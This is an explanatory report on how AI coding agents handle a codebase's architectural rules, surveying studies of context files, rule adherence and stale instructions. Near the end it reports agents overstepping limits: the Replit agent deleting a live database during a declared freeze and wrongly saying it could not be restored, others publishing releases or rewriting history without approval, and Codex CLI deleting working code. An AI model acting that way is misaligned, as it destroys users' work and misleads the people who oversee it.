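# Keeping AI Coding Agents Within a Codebase's Architecture: What Fails, What Works and What It Demands of Programmers

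## What architectural constraints are and how they reach a coding agent

A coding agent is a large language model that runs in a loop with tools for reading a codebase, editing its files, running commands and submitting the result. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor are well-known examples. A programmer gives the agent a task in ordinary language, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and gets back a finished change.

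Most sizable codebases have rules about their structure. A team may decide that one part of the program must never use another part directly, or that all access to stored data must go through a single folder. These rules, called architectural constraints, govern how a team divides a system into parts and how those parts may use each other. A program that breaks one usually still runs, and problems appear only later, when somebody tries to change it, so an agent can easily break a constraint without anyone noticing.

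Agents leave traces in the projects where people use them, such as configuration files or a line in the change history that names the agent as co-author. In *Agentic Much?* (2026), Robbes, Matricon and colleagues searched for these traces in 128,018 active GitHub projects and estimated that 22 to 29% had used an agent by February 21, 2026. The upper figure allows for programmers switching the traces off. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) had put the share at 15 to 19% in mid-October 2025.

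The figure has risen since. In *Agentic Very Much!*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) repeated the count in early April and found 26 to 33% for the older projects and 72 to 76% for projects created after late August 2025. Many of the newer projects are tools for AI agents, so their percentage is probably higher than that of software at large.

The share of code written by AI can be far higher at a company that builds the models. On October 26, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company submits to the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Citing the filing, Montoro (2026) reported in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* that the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September, while engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing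 code line by line. The filing does not define a contribution, which could mean a line or a whole set of changes.

### How a coding agent works

The language model takes in text and produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns that text into actions. Robbes and colleagues describe this process as a loop. The harness sends the model the task and a list of available tools. The model outputs a request in a fixed format, for instance to open a file or run a command. The harness carries out the request, in some setups only after the programmer approves it, then adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model's output marks the task as complete.

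Given a task such as "implement this feature and make sure the tests pass", an agent typically looks through the codebase for relevant code, edits until the program compiles, and keeps editing until the tests pass. It uses error messages from the compiler and the tests to guide its edits.

A large codebase does not fit in the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once, so the agent works from the files it has opened and whatever else the harness has supplied. By default, it also carries nothing over from one session to the next. If it works out how the folders relate, that knowledge is lost when the session ends unless somebody, possibly the agent itself, writes it to a file. Many teams therefore keep project instructions in a context file, a text file usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent loads at the start of each session.

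An agent's work often enters the shared codebase as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that other people can read and discuss before anyone merges it. A programmer reviews the proposal and approves it, asks for changes or turns it down. Programs called linters also scan the source code for forbidden or suspicious patterns without running it. A continuous integration service automatically builds the program and runs its tests and linters on each proposed change, and a team can set it to block the merge if anything fails.

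### Architecture and its erosion

*Foundations for the Study of Software Architecture* (Perry and Wolf, 1992), the classic account, defines an architecture as elements, form and rationale. The elements are the parts that process data, the data itself, and whatever connects the two. The form consists of constraints on those elements, including limits on how they may interact. The rationale is the reasons for the choices. Perry and Wolf wanted architects to set only the necessary constraints and leave implementers free to decide the rest. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) defines architecture more briefly as the design decisions that govern how a system is organized.

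Perry and Wolf took much of their thinking from buildings. In their usage, architectural erosion results from violations of the architecture, which are like knocking out a load-bearing wall. The system becomes brittle and harder to change. They used "drift" for what happens when people work without much sense of the architecture. Drift seldom causes a disaster, but it blurs the structure, which makes it easier to violate. Later authors mostly use "architecture erosion" for the whole process, the growing gap between the structure a team intends and the structure the code has.

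A small example makes this concrete. Suppose an online bookshop keeps its code in three folders:

```
client/      runs in the customer's browser
server/      answers requests from the browser
database/    reads and writes the stored data
```

The team has two rules: the client never imports the server, and only the database folder may import the database library, a ready-made package for sending queries to the database. An import is a statement that lets one file use code from another file or a library. Both rules are dependency rules, which are architectural constraints on which parts of the code may import a given part or library. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) includes a very similar pair in a sample context file.

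The team has reasons for both. Code in the client folder goes to every customer's computer, and the server folder holds things that customers should not receive. Keeping the database library in one folder means the team has to change only that folder if it ever replaces the library.

### A change that works and breaks a rule

Now a programmer asks an agent to show on each book's page how many copies are in stock. The agent opens the server file that prepares the page, imports the database library there, and writes a one-line query to get the number. It also adds a test that checks that the page shows a 3 for a book with three copies in the warehouse. The new test and all the old ones pass. The feature works, but the change breaks the second rule.

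A version that followed the rule would put the query in a function inside the database folder and call that function from the server. Customers would see the same page. But after forty shortcuts like the first one, a team that wants to change its database library has to search the whole server for queries.

An agent can also break the first rule by reusing existing code, which is good practice nearly everywhere else. If the client needs to calculate a discount and a function in the server folder already does so, the agent may import that function.

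Ordinary tests miss both breaches because they only run the program on chosen inputs and compare the output with what the programmer expected. A dependency rule governs which files may contain which import statements, and two versions of a program can differ in their imports while producing identical output. In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) wrote that a modification can usually be made "in many different ways, all correct" when judged by the program's behaviour, but that some of these extend the design naturally while others are patches stuck onto it.

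This matters more for an agent than it did for Naur's programmers, because an agent often stops once the tests pass, and the bookshop's tests pass whether or not the code follows the rule. Agents also work at a scale that makes the problem harder. Larsen and Moghaddam observe that they operate on files and functions, whereas architecture lies in the relations between modules. The bookshop's server file looks fine on its own. To see the fault, a reader has to know which folder the file is in and what that folder may use.

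A team could write a test that checks the source files for forbidden imports, but Ghimire and Damian report from earlier studies that teams often define architectural rules and rarely test them.

### Four routes from the team to the agent

The most direct way to give an agent a rule is to put it in the prompt. For example, a programmer asks for the stock count and adds that the query belongs in the database folder. Robbes and colleagues note that detailed instructions also save the agent some searching, and that a programmer can interrupt and correct it midway. A reviewer's objection can also reach the agent as a further prompt. But the instruction lasts only as long as the session, and the programmer has to foresee which rule the task will involve. Someone who asks for a number on a web page may not be thinking about database imports.

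With a context file, nobody has to remember the two rules, because somebody writes them down once and every session starts with them. However, the text takes up room in the context window and competes for the model's attention with the task, the code and whatever else accumulates during the work. The rules are still instructions, which the model may not follow. Somebody also has to keep the file accurate, and some files contain rules that the code already breaks.

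Even without written rules, the agent learns a good deal from the surrounding code. If every server file it opens gets its data by calling functions in the database folder, it can copy that pattern, but if it opens an old file that queries the database directly, it can copy that bad pattern too. Ghimire and Damian describe the mixed signals an agent gets when a context file states a rule and the code next to it does the opposite.

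Imitation is also a weak way to learn prohibitions, because code that obeys a prohibition shows no sign of it. The client folder contains no imports from the server, but an agent reading that folder cannot tell whether the team forbids such imports or has never needed one.

Unlike all of these, an executable check is a program, such as a linter with a rule about imports, that tests the code after the agent has written it and reports or blocks violations. In the bookshop it would reject the new server file with an error message naming the forbidden import. Once the harness passes that message back, the agent can revise its work much as it does after a failed compilation, even if it never read the rule. But somebody must first turn the rule into a program. That is feasible for both bookshop rules, because a program can find import statements in the text. It is much harder for a rule such as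 "put new code where a colleague would look for it".

### What programmers know and do not write down

All four routes require the rule to exist outside a programmer's head. Naur doubted that the most important knowledge about a program can exist there. He held that programmers build up a "theory" of their program, which lets them explain how it relates to the world it serves, why each part is the way it is, and how best to fit in a new demand. In his view, the code and its documentation are by-products of this theory and cannot replace it.

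His main example was a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. One group had written it, and a second group wanted to extend it to handle a slightly larger language. The second group had the full annotated code, extensive design notes and the first group's personal advice. Even so, in several major cases it proposed additions that ignored facilities the compiler already had and would have destroyed the design's simplicity. The documentation discussed those facilities at length. The first group spotted the problem at once and could suggest simple solutions that fit the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the first group's advice. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless.

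Naur concluded that newcomers have to work closely with people who already hold the theory, and that rebuilding it from documentation alone is impossible. Ghimire and Damian apply this to agents. A human newcomer picks up the architecture over weeks by reading code and talking to colleagues. An agent starts every session as a newcomer and has only what it can read in the code and what somebody gives it.

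Naur ran no experiment and relied on his own experience or accounts from people involved. Agents now make working changes to unfamiliar codebases every day, which is hard to reconcile with his strictest claims if correct behavior is the only test. But he acknowledged that a change can behave correctly and still damage the design, and more recent observation supports him on that point. Robbes and colleagues cite a study of 19 developers working with the agent Cursor, in which the main barrier to success was the agent's lack of project-specific and unwritten knowledge. The agent did better when developers supplied this knowledge.

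Dependency rules are easier to write down than most such knowledge, but it is easy to leave out the reasons for them, and an agent that has only the rule can follow it and still do the wrong thing. Suppose the bookshop's client needs the list of countries the shop delivers to, which is in the server folder. A programmer who knows why the client may not import the server would move the list to a new folder that both can use. An agent that knows only the rule may well copy the list into the client, which breaks no rule but leaves the shop with two lists to keep in sync.

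## What developers write in context files, and whether it is true

Many teams use context files to describe their architecture to agents. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, checked 22,854 popular GitHub projects in October and found an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in 26.3% of them. About 70% of the files covered architecture. Earlier studies of other samples found similar shares. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and Kashiwa, 2025) reports 68.1% of 2,303 files, and *Decoding the Configuration of AI Coding Agents* (2025), as cited by Ghimire and Damian, reports 72.6% of 328 files written for Claude Code.

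Much of what developers write in context files is description. A typical file lists the main folders and what each one holds, which helps an agent find its way around but doesn't prohibit anything. In Zarzycki's census, 86.2% of the projects with a context file included some general knowledge about the project, while 54.3% had a rule on that subject. These percentages are rough because language models sorted the statements by topic, and Zarzycki's own classification of 60 statements matched the models' broad topics only about half the time.

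On average, 74% of a project's instructions also come without a reason, so an agent that reads them can easily repeat the mistake with the bookshop's list of delivery countries.

### How rules get into the file

In *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) compared what programmers consider important with what they write down. The researchers collected 7,310 rules from 83 open-source projects whose developers used AI code editors such as Cursor, which have their own versions of the context file. They sorted the rules into 25 categories and asked 99 practitioners to rate the importance of each category from 1 to 5.

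System architecture got the highest average importance rating, 4.25, but made up only 2.67% of the rules. Workflow conventions, such as running the tests before every commit (a saved set of changes), were the largest category at 9.29%, but their importance rating was in the bottom quarter. Just over half of the rules concerned the development process or the details of writing code, including formatting. A broader group for architecture and design made up 18.55% of the rules, but most of those were about general design principles and which technologies to use.

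The contrast is smaller than it sounds, because all 25 categories averaged between 3.61 and 4.25, so the practitioners thought nearly all of them were fairly important. The number of rules is also a poor measure of their importance. One line that keeps the client away from the server covers every file in the bookshop's client folder, while a team can easily write thirty lines about formatting. More than nine in ten of the projects also had at most three contributors, who may feel little need to write down boundaries they all know.

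Still, the way people write these files can leave out architectural rules. In the survey, 72% said they refine rules drafted by an AI, and 48% said they add rules only when the AI makes a mistake (they could choose more than one answer). Cai and colleagues point out that mistakes in formatting or file placement are easy to see and to address in a short instruction. A forbidden import is much harder to see, so a team that waits for mistakes may never write a rule against it.

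When programmers do respond to an error, they usually add a line, often a prohibition, and leave the existing text alone. About 78% of the respondents said that AI errors prompt them to change their rules, but only 32 of the 504 changes that Cai and colleagues could explain from the project histories were corrections. Of those 32, 22 added a new rule. Cai and colleagues suspect that the numbers differ because annoying errors stick in people's memories. The histories probably also miss some corrections, because a programmer who adds "never do X" after a bad session may not mention the session in the commit message. Zarzycki found prohibitions in 77.8% of the projects with context files, but only 10.8% cited an incident or other evidence for any of their instructions.

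### Folders and files

Nobody compiles a context file or runs tests on it, so a mistake can stay there for a long time. In *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Treude and Baltes (2026) searched the context files of 356 projects for names of functions, files and libraries that had been in the code when the team first committed the context file but had since vanished. They found at least one in 23.0% of the projects. One AGENTS.md file still referred to a conversion script that was no longer in the project. But the vanished names made up only 1.27% of all the names checked, and when one of the researchers inspected 50 of the vanished names, only 32 were definitely errors.

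Ghimire and Damian checked whether the folders and files named in context files exist, since agents use these paths to find their way around a project. They used a program to extract everything that looked like a path from 3,602 context files in 3,346 projects and search for it in the corresponding project. The program could not find 5.3% of the 41,090 paths. Many of these were not mistakes, for instance because the path was only an example. Ghimire and Damian manually reviewed 180 missing paths and judged 42% of them to be real errors, which puts the overall error rate at about 2.2%. They estimated a rate of 3.5% for READMEs, which introduce projects to human readers.

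Slightly more than half of the real errors were there from the start. Some files, for example, described a planned layout that nobody built. The other errors appeared when somebody moved or deleted a folder. Teams, or their agents, fixed 61% of the claims that went stale this way, mostly in the same commit that changed the code. Claims that they did not fix immediately tended to stay wrong.

### Rules that the code already breaks

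Dependency rules were much less accurate. They are also harder to check, because somebody has to work out which folders a phrase such as "the GUI" refers to. Ghimire and Damian searched the context files for sentences that combined words such as "never" or "must not" with words such as "import", and found 1,645 candidates. A language model picked out the 357 that were dependency rules and translated them into lists of folders, exceptions and forbidden imports. About half were too vague to check. Some of the remaining sentences held several rules, so the final set was 184 rules from 115 projects.

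Ghimire reviewed every translated rule by hand. An ordinary program then compared each rule with the code's import statements as they stood on the day the rule was written and at the end of the study period in early 2026.

The program flagged 51 rules as already broken on the first day. Manual review confirmed 33 of them, or 18% of the total. In most of the others, the check did not match what the rule meant. The true share is probably higher than 18%, because the program missed violations in 5 of 40 rules that had seemed fine. Developers rarely repaired the code, and 50 of the 51 flagged rules still had violations at the end, although the study covered only about two months for a typical context file.

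| Rule, shortened | Forbidden imports on the first day | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Do not import MUI (a library of interface components) | 132 | 74 |
| Do not import `encoding/json` in business code | 107 | 107 |
| `hopsworks_common` must not import `hsfs` or `hsml` | 127 | 124 |
| No dependencies on the legacy folder `pkg/og/` | 21 | 21 |
| `io` only depends on `core` | 0 | 0 |

In 26 of the 33 confirmed cases, all the forbidden imports were older than the project's first context file, so the code already broke the rule when the team wrote it. Several of these rules are part of a migration, such as a move away from an old library. The project dropping MUI noted in its context file that the removal was under way, and its MUI imports fell by almost half. Most of the files contained no such note.

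Ghimire and Damian also compared agent-assisted commits with other commits, using 7,480 commits that touched code under one of the rules. Of the 1,728 with visible traces of an agent, 5 added a violation (0.29%), against 9 of the other 5,752 (0.16%). Within projects, the odds of a violation were 2.6 times as high for agent-assisted commits, but with only 14 violations the 95% interval runs from 0.7 to 10.2, which is compatible with both no difference and a very large one. They estimate that detecting a difference as large as that between 0.29% and 0.16% would take about 54,000 commits.

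Even a sample of that size would leave problems. Some agents leave no trace, so part of their work ends up in the comparison group. People may also give agents different or larger tasks than they do themselves. The low rates are weak evidence that agents obey the rules, because the count includes every commit that touched a covered file, even if the task gave no reason to import anything forbidden.

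### When the file and the code disagree

A new colleague who reads that business code must not import `encoding/json`, and then finds 107 imports of it, will probably ask somebody, but an agent often has to decide alone what to do. The researchers relate this to an older distinction between prescriptive architecture (the structure a team wants) and descriptive architecture (the structure the code has), which context files mix in one list.

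Suppose forty of the bookshop's server files still import the database library when the team writes its rule against doing so. An agent that has to add a query could apply the rule only to new code, putting the query in the database folder and leaving the old files alone. It could decide that the rule is out of date and import the library as the forty files do. Or it could treat all forty as mistakes and rewrite them, turning a one-line task into a forty-file change. The agent can't tell from the rule or the code which of these the team wants.

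In experiments, when a context file and the code conflict, agents have mostly followed the file. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) gave agents a written standard and working code that did the opposite. The agents followed the standard in all 39 trials, even where it led to worse code.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, tested this on a larger scale in October. They built 40 small Python projects, each with an outdated context file. For example, a file might prescribe `print` for progress messages when all the existing code used Python's logging tools. The agent had to add a feature, which required four or five choices between the convention in the file and the one in the code. Each convention was in the file for some projects and in the code for others, so a model's general tendency to use one of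 them could not explain the result. Claude Code, running Sonnet 5.5, and Codex CLI, running GPT-6 Sol, each did every project twice under each condition.

With nothing added to the setup, 90.1% of the choices matched the outdated file and 4.2% matched the code. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in its final reply in 79 of 80 runs but still usually followed the file. In one reply, it said the existing modules went against the outdated CLAUDE.md.

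Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in only 2 of its 80 runs. In 20 runs, it rewrote working code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines from 9 existing files. The projects' original tests failed in 17 of those 20. In one project, the rest of the program relied on a type that Codex CLI replaced with plain text constants, so the old tests could no longer import the type.

Xu and Wu attribute this to how the context file and the code reach the model. The harness passes the context file as an instruction, while the code arrives as output from a file-reading tool. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output so that a malicious command hidden in a web page or a file cannot take over the agent. This training also leads models to favor an outdated line in a context file over the code that line once described.

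### One added sentence and its cost

If this is right, another instruction should be able to reverse the outcome. Xu and Wu added one sentence to the user's personal context file, which the agent loads in every project. The sentence instructs the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when a repository's documentation and code disagree, and to point out each inconsistency in its final reply.

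The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. Codex CLI stopped rewriting existing code, and all tests passed in all 160 runs with the sentence, compared with 89.4% of runs without it. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, since a model might follow such a clear tiebreaker regardless of why it had favored the file before.

The added sentence has a drawback that the experiment could not measure, because in all 40 projects the file was out of date and the code was right. For dependency rules, the reverse seems to be more common. Ghimire and Damian confirmed 33 rules that the code broke from the first day, mostly through older imports, and their program found only four that the code followed at first and broke later. In the project with 107 imports of `encoding/json`, an agent given the added sentence would have good reason to ignore the team's rule and add another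 import, even though the team is trying to change that code.

Where all the code already follows a rule, the sentence should do no harm, because there is no disagreement to settle. Its effect is harder to predict when most files follow a rule and a few old ones break it. Xu and Wu's projects were consistent, so their results do not cover this case, which is probably common in older codebases.

Asking the agent to report inconsistencies looks useful even without the rest of the sentence, because the programmer can then decide whether to fix the file or the code. Both agents reported conflicts in every run with the full sentence, but Xu and Wu did not test the request separately. Claude Code's runs without the sentence also show that an agent can report a conflict and still write the wrong code.

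Ghimire and Damian suggest changing the rule itself, so that it includes the goal, the current exceptions and the direction of change. In the bookshop's context file, that might look like this:

```
Only database/ may import the database library.
Exception: server/reports/ still imports it. We are moving those queries.
New code must follow the rule. Do not change the old files
unless the task is to move them.
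```

An agent that reads this does not have to guess why the old files look the way they do. Neither pair of researchers has tested such wording, though, and somebody has to update the exceptions as the old imports disappear.

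## Whether agents follow written rules and prohibitions

Suppose the bookshop's context file says that only the database folder may import the database library, and an agent finishes a task without breaking the rule. The agent may have obeyed the rule, but it may also have put the query in the right folder by copying the code around it, or the task may not have needed a query. If the rule did change the agent's work, somebody still has to check whether the work got better.

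Researchers often treat whether agents follow rules and whether those rules help as one question, which makes their results look more contradictory than they are. Some report that agents follow most of what a context file says, others that the files do not help, and one group that random rules help as much as expert ones. Much of the disagreement arises because the experiments defined success differently.

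### A rule that no agent follows by accident

Whether an agent follows written rules is easiest to test with a rule it would never follow by chance. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) told Claude Code to start every function it wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`, supposedly for an internal audit system. The experiment covered 1,650 sessions and 16,050 functions in two codebases, mostly with the model Sonnet 4.6. The comment appeared in roughly two thirds of functions when the agent was given the rule, and in none of 1,669 functions when it was not.

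McMillan then varied four features of the context file that programmers often worry about:

| Feature | Versions tested | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the rule | five places from top to bottom | 61.8% to 67.7% |
| Splitting the instructions | one, two and four files | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
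| A contradicting rule in a second file | absent, present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

Length, position, splitting and contradiction made no statistically detectable difference. For length and contradiction, a further analysis favored no effect by a factor of about ten to twenty. The evidence on position and splitting is weaker and doesn't rule out effects of up to about 6 percentage points. The results also may not hold for files much longer than 500 lines.

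The task affected how often the agent followed the rule far more than the file did. The agent added the comment to 84.4% of functions when it built a simple button, but to only 45.1% when it reorganized an existing sidebar. The sidebar was the only task that modified existing code, and it differed from the others in many other ways, so the lower rate doesn't show that agents follow rules less often when they modify existing code.

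Agents also complied less as a session went on. Each additional function lowered the odds of compliance by 5.6% on average. If an agent added the comment to 80% of first functions, this rate would reduce that to about 69% by the eleventh. The actual decline varied by task. It was steep when the agent built an analytics page, but there was none on average when it added a login system. In sessions where the agent omitted the comment at least once, it typically first did so at the fourth function, and it still added the comment 55% of the time after that. McMillan noticed this pattern while analyzing the data and hadn't planned to test for it, so the finding needs to be replicated.

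A rule requiring a comment in every function is an imperfect stand-in for a dependency rule, which may apply once in a session or never. The absolute compliance rates also depend on the model. Opus 4.6, the larger model, complied less often than Sonnet 4.6 under the same conditions (54.9% against 67.7%). Both models are now several versions old, and newer agents followed the context file in about 90% of their choices in Xu and Wu's October experiment.

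### Many rules at once

A real context file contains many rules, and a team usually wants all of them to hold. Suppose there are 20 and the agent follows each one 97% of the time. If the failures are independent, so that breaking one rule makes breaking another neither more nor less likely, the chance that all 20 hold is

```
0.97 × 0.97 × ... × 0.97  (20 times)  ≈  0.54
```

An agent that looks very reliable on any single rule would then follow all the rules in only about 54% of tasks. To follow them all in 95% of tasks, it would have to follow each rule about 99.7% of the time.

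*OCTOBENCH* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark paper, suggests that the assumption of independence is wrong. It tested eight models on 217 coding tasks, each with about 33 yes-or-no checks. The checks covered the user's request, the context file and other instructions, including technical ones such as the correct format for using a tool. Language models judged the full record of each run, so an agent that broke a rule halfway through failed that check even if the final code worked.

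On average, the models passed 80 to 86% of the checks, but they passed every check in only 10 to 28% of the tasks. Perfect runs would have been much rarer if failures were independent. With a pass rate of 85.6% and 33 independent checks, the best model would have had a perfect run less than 1% of the time, but its actual rate was 28.1%. Some checks did not apply in every run, but even with half as many, the expected rate would be only about 8%. Failures therefore seem to cluster, with some runs breaking many rules and others none. If the same is true of the file with 20 rules, agents would comply fully in more than 54% of tasks.

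The true share of perfect runs could be well above the reported 10 to 28%, because the judges may have wrongly failed some checks. If a judge failed a random 2% of the checks that an agent had met, it would make about half of all perfect runs look imperfect. On a sample of about 200 checks, the automated verdict agreed with human experts 81.5% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 91% of the time.

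Ding and colleagues also told four of the models which checks they had failed and let them try again, and all four improved. On the selected tasks, the share of runs that passed every check rose from 38.4% to 45.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 21.4% to 38.2% for ChatGLM-4.6. More than half of the runs still failed at least one check after this feedback.

### Rules the agent would have met anyway

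A benchmark score also includes rules that the agent would follow without being told. If a file tells the agent to use clear variable names and it always does so anyway, the benchmark still counts the rule as followed. In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) tried to separate such cases from real obedience.

To see what models do by default, the researchers ran tasks with a rule removed, using nine models. If at least five behaved the same way, the researchers could label the rule as matching the default or going against it. These runs helped label 287 of the 642 rules. The other labels come from earlier curation or have no clear origin. The researchers then tested 12 models on 60 coding tasks and compared each model's score on all the rules with its score on those that went against the default.

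Across all the rules, the models scored between 72.1% and 85.9%. Every model did worse on rules that went against the default, by 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points, with scores between 66.1% and 78.6%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest on both measures.

Coincidence inflates the scores, but most of the compliance is probably real, since the models still followed at least 66% of the rules that went against their default behavior. Counting only those rules doesn't fully correct for coincidence, because a model may sometimes meet a rule by chance even if most models don't. McMillan's experiment avoids this problem, but only for one rule.

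The exact percentages in Harness-IF are not very reliable. A language model was used in 86.8% of the verdicts, and when another model rejudged a small sample, the two agreed only 62.1% of the time. For rules that ordinary programs could check entirely, the gap between the two scores was larger, averaging 13.1 points, but those rules were also of a different kind.

Compliance by coincidence is a bigger problem when testing prohibitions about structure. Most tasks in the bookshop give an agent no reason to import the server into the client, so an agent that never read the rule would have an almost perfect record. A fair test needs tasks where breaking the rule would be useful, such as a change to the client that needs the discount function already on the server. The low violation rates that Ghimire and Damian found in real commits are weak evidence of rule-following for the same reason.

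### Obedient agents that solve no more tasks

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) examined whether context files are useful by giving four agents real programming tasks with and without them. The tasks included 300 from SWE-bench, a benchmark of problems from open-source projects, and 138 new ones from 12 projects whose developers had written their own context files. An agent succeeded if its code passed a set of tests.

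The developers' files raised the agents' success rate by 2.4 percentage points on average, and files written by an AI lowered it by 0.5 points on SWE-bench and 2 points on the new tasks. None of these differences was statistically significant. The increase in the cost of running the agents was clearer, at 20 to 23% with AI-written files and somewhat less with the developers' files.

The agents tended to follow the context files, so disobedience does not explain the lack of improvement. When a context file mentioned `uv`, a tool for managing Python libraries, the agents used it 1.6 times per task, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when no file mentioned it. Differences between projects may explain part of that gap. But with a context file, the agents also ran more tests, searched more files and used more of the project's own tools, which accounts for the extra cost. Descriptions of the codebase,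 which many teams include, did not help the agents reach the relevant files sooner.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, repeated the comparison with newer models and looked at why agents failed. Across 288 runs on 17 tasks, context files again made no detectable difference, though the study was too small to detect a modest effect. Claude Code solved 53.3% of its tasks without a file and 55.6% with one, while Codex went from 58.8% to 56.9%. In one failed task, the agent had to refresh a login token before it expired, but it instead wrote code that tried again after the login had failed. Nothing in the project's context file would have prevented this, because the agent needed better judgment about the design.

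One instruction did seem to save time, a benefit that success rates don't measure. A project's file warned that its full test suite took more than 20 minutes. With that warning, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per session instead of 3.7, and the average session dropped from about 45 minutes to 34. However, Khatri found this in a post hoc analysis of five tasks, and Codex showed no such change.

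### Random rules and expert rules

In *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code with Opus 4.6 over 5,000 times, changing only the context file. Most SWE-bench tasks could not show an effect of the file because the agent solved them either every time or never, so the main comparison used 58 tasks that it had solved in one or two out of three attempts.

The agent solved 50.0% of these tasks without rules and 63.8% with rules, whether the researchers had chosen the rules carefully or taken them at random from other people's projects. It did slightly better with rules for the wrong kind of software than with rules for the right kind, and shuffling the sentences made little difference. Zhang and colleagues suggest that any set of instructions makes the model work more carefully.

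It would be an overstatement to say the data establish this.

Individually, none of the seven rule sets was significantly better than no rules. The researchers' main evidence that rules help is that all seven scored higher than the run without rules. But all seven were compared with that same run, so an unlucky result there would make every rule set look good. When the researchers reran the same 58 tasks three times without rules, the agent solved 60.3%, which equals or beats five of the seven rule sets. Random and expert rules may perform alike because neither improves the success rate much.

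Zhang and colleagues also removed rules one at a time from a set of 18, using 35 tasks to measure the effect. Removing any of three prohibitions lowered the success rate by more than 5 percentage points: do not refactor unrelated code, do not install new dependencies, and do not modify unrelated files. Removing any of four positive instructions, such as "follow the existing code style", raised it by more than 5 points. Removing any of the other 11 rules, two of which were prohibitions, made little difference.

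A change of 5.7 percentage points is two of the 35 tasks. Only the rule against unrelated refactoring had a large effect (seven tasks), and that effect would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for testing 18 rules. In another test, the rule against new dependencies, used alone, coincided with failures in 4 of 17 tasks that the agent usually solved. The advice to prefer prohibitions is therefore a reasonable hypothesis, but there is little evidence for it.

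### How these results fit together

The obedience studies measure whether agents follow rules, while the usefulness studies measure whether rules help agents complete tasks. In the bookshop, following the database rule takes more steps than a direct query, and the tests pass either way. A study that measures success by tests would therefore record extra steps and no benefit, even though the rule had the effect the team wanted. For the same reason, a team should not delete "follow the existing code style" because it seemed to lower the success rate in 35 bug fixes.

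The choice of tasks explains much of the remaining difference between the two larger studies. An improvement of 13.8 points on Zhang and colleagues' 58 tasks means eight more tasks solved. If the rules changed nothing in the benchmark's other 442 tasks, the improvement across all 500 would be 1.6 points. Gloaguen and colleagues could easily have missed an effect of that size, and the 2.4 points they measured for the developers' files are compatible with it.

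### Broken prohibitions in practice

The best-known case of an ignored prohibition comes from July 2025. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with the coding agent on Replit, a service for creating and running software in the browser. He had declared a freeze and told the agent to make no more changes without his permission. As he reported on X, the agent then deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It also told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data.

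Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied publicly that this was unacceptable and should never be possible. The company began separating development databases from live ones so that an agent working on code could not reach real data. Masad also pointed to Replit's one-click restore and promised a mode for planning with the agent without letting it change anything. These remedies limit what the agent can do, whether or not it follows instructions.

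Less dramatic cases are common. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 real sessions, recorded up to April 2026, using a language model to find places where a developer objected to something the agent had done. Of the 16,118 episodes found, 38.3% involved a breach of an explicit instruction, more than any other type of problem. The share was 49.5% for agents that run in a command line and 32.3% for those inside a code editor. Some agents kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them to stop, and others marked tasks as done without waiting for the required approval.

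Developers objected less often per message over time, but broken instructions made up a growing share of the objections. Agents seem to have improved faster at writing correct code than at following constraints. These figures do not measure how often agents break rules, because nobody counted the rules agents followed. They also leave out anything developers did not notice or mention, and a forbidden import is easy to miss.

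Eleven of the 16,118 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, and in most of them, as in the Replit case, the agent did something it had no authority to do. One agent published a release without confirmation. Another rewrote a project's change history and deleted unsaved work. That share is tiny, but Tang and colleagues point out that developers were often watching and stepped in. Of the episodes with a visible resolution, 91.5% needed a correction from the developer.

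### Why agents break rules they have read

One common explanation is that instructions compete. When two contradict each other, the agent has to break one, and experiments show some patterns in which one it breaks. In 32 conflict tasks, Ding and colleagues found that all eight models usually favored both the user's request and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) over the project's documentation. Huang and colleagues tested older models on four artificial conflicts and found that the models gave context files the same priority as user requests and system prompts, and ranked all three above tool descriptions. The ranking evidently depends on the models and the conflict.

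This explains little when no instructions contradict each other. Agents may also follow each rule less reliably when there are many, but for files of ordinary length this remains a conjecture. McMillan's longer files did not reduce obedience, but their extra text was ordinary project guidance, and the agent had only one unusual rule to remember. Zhang and colleagues went up to 50 rules without a drop in the success rate, but they did not measure whether the agent followed the rules.

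Another explanation is that the model may give a rule less weight as the session grows and the rule lies further back in the context window. Several results fit this. Obedience fell over McMillan's sessions, and most models in OctoBench did worse in runs with more steps, although longer runs may also have involved harder tasks. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in long conversations models increasingly break prohibitions but keep following requirements. Its explanation is that a prohibition from the second message competes for the model's attention with everything after it.

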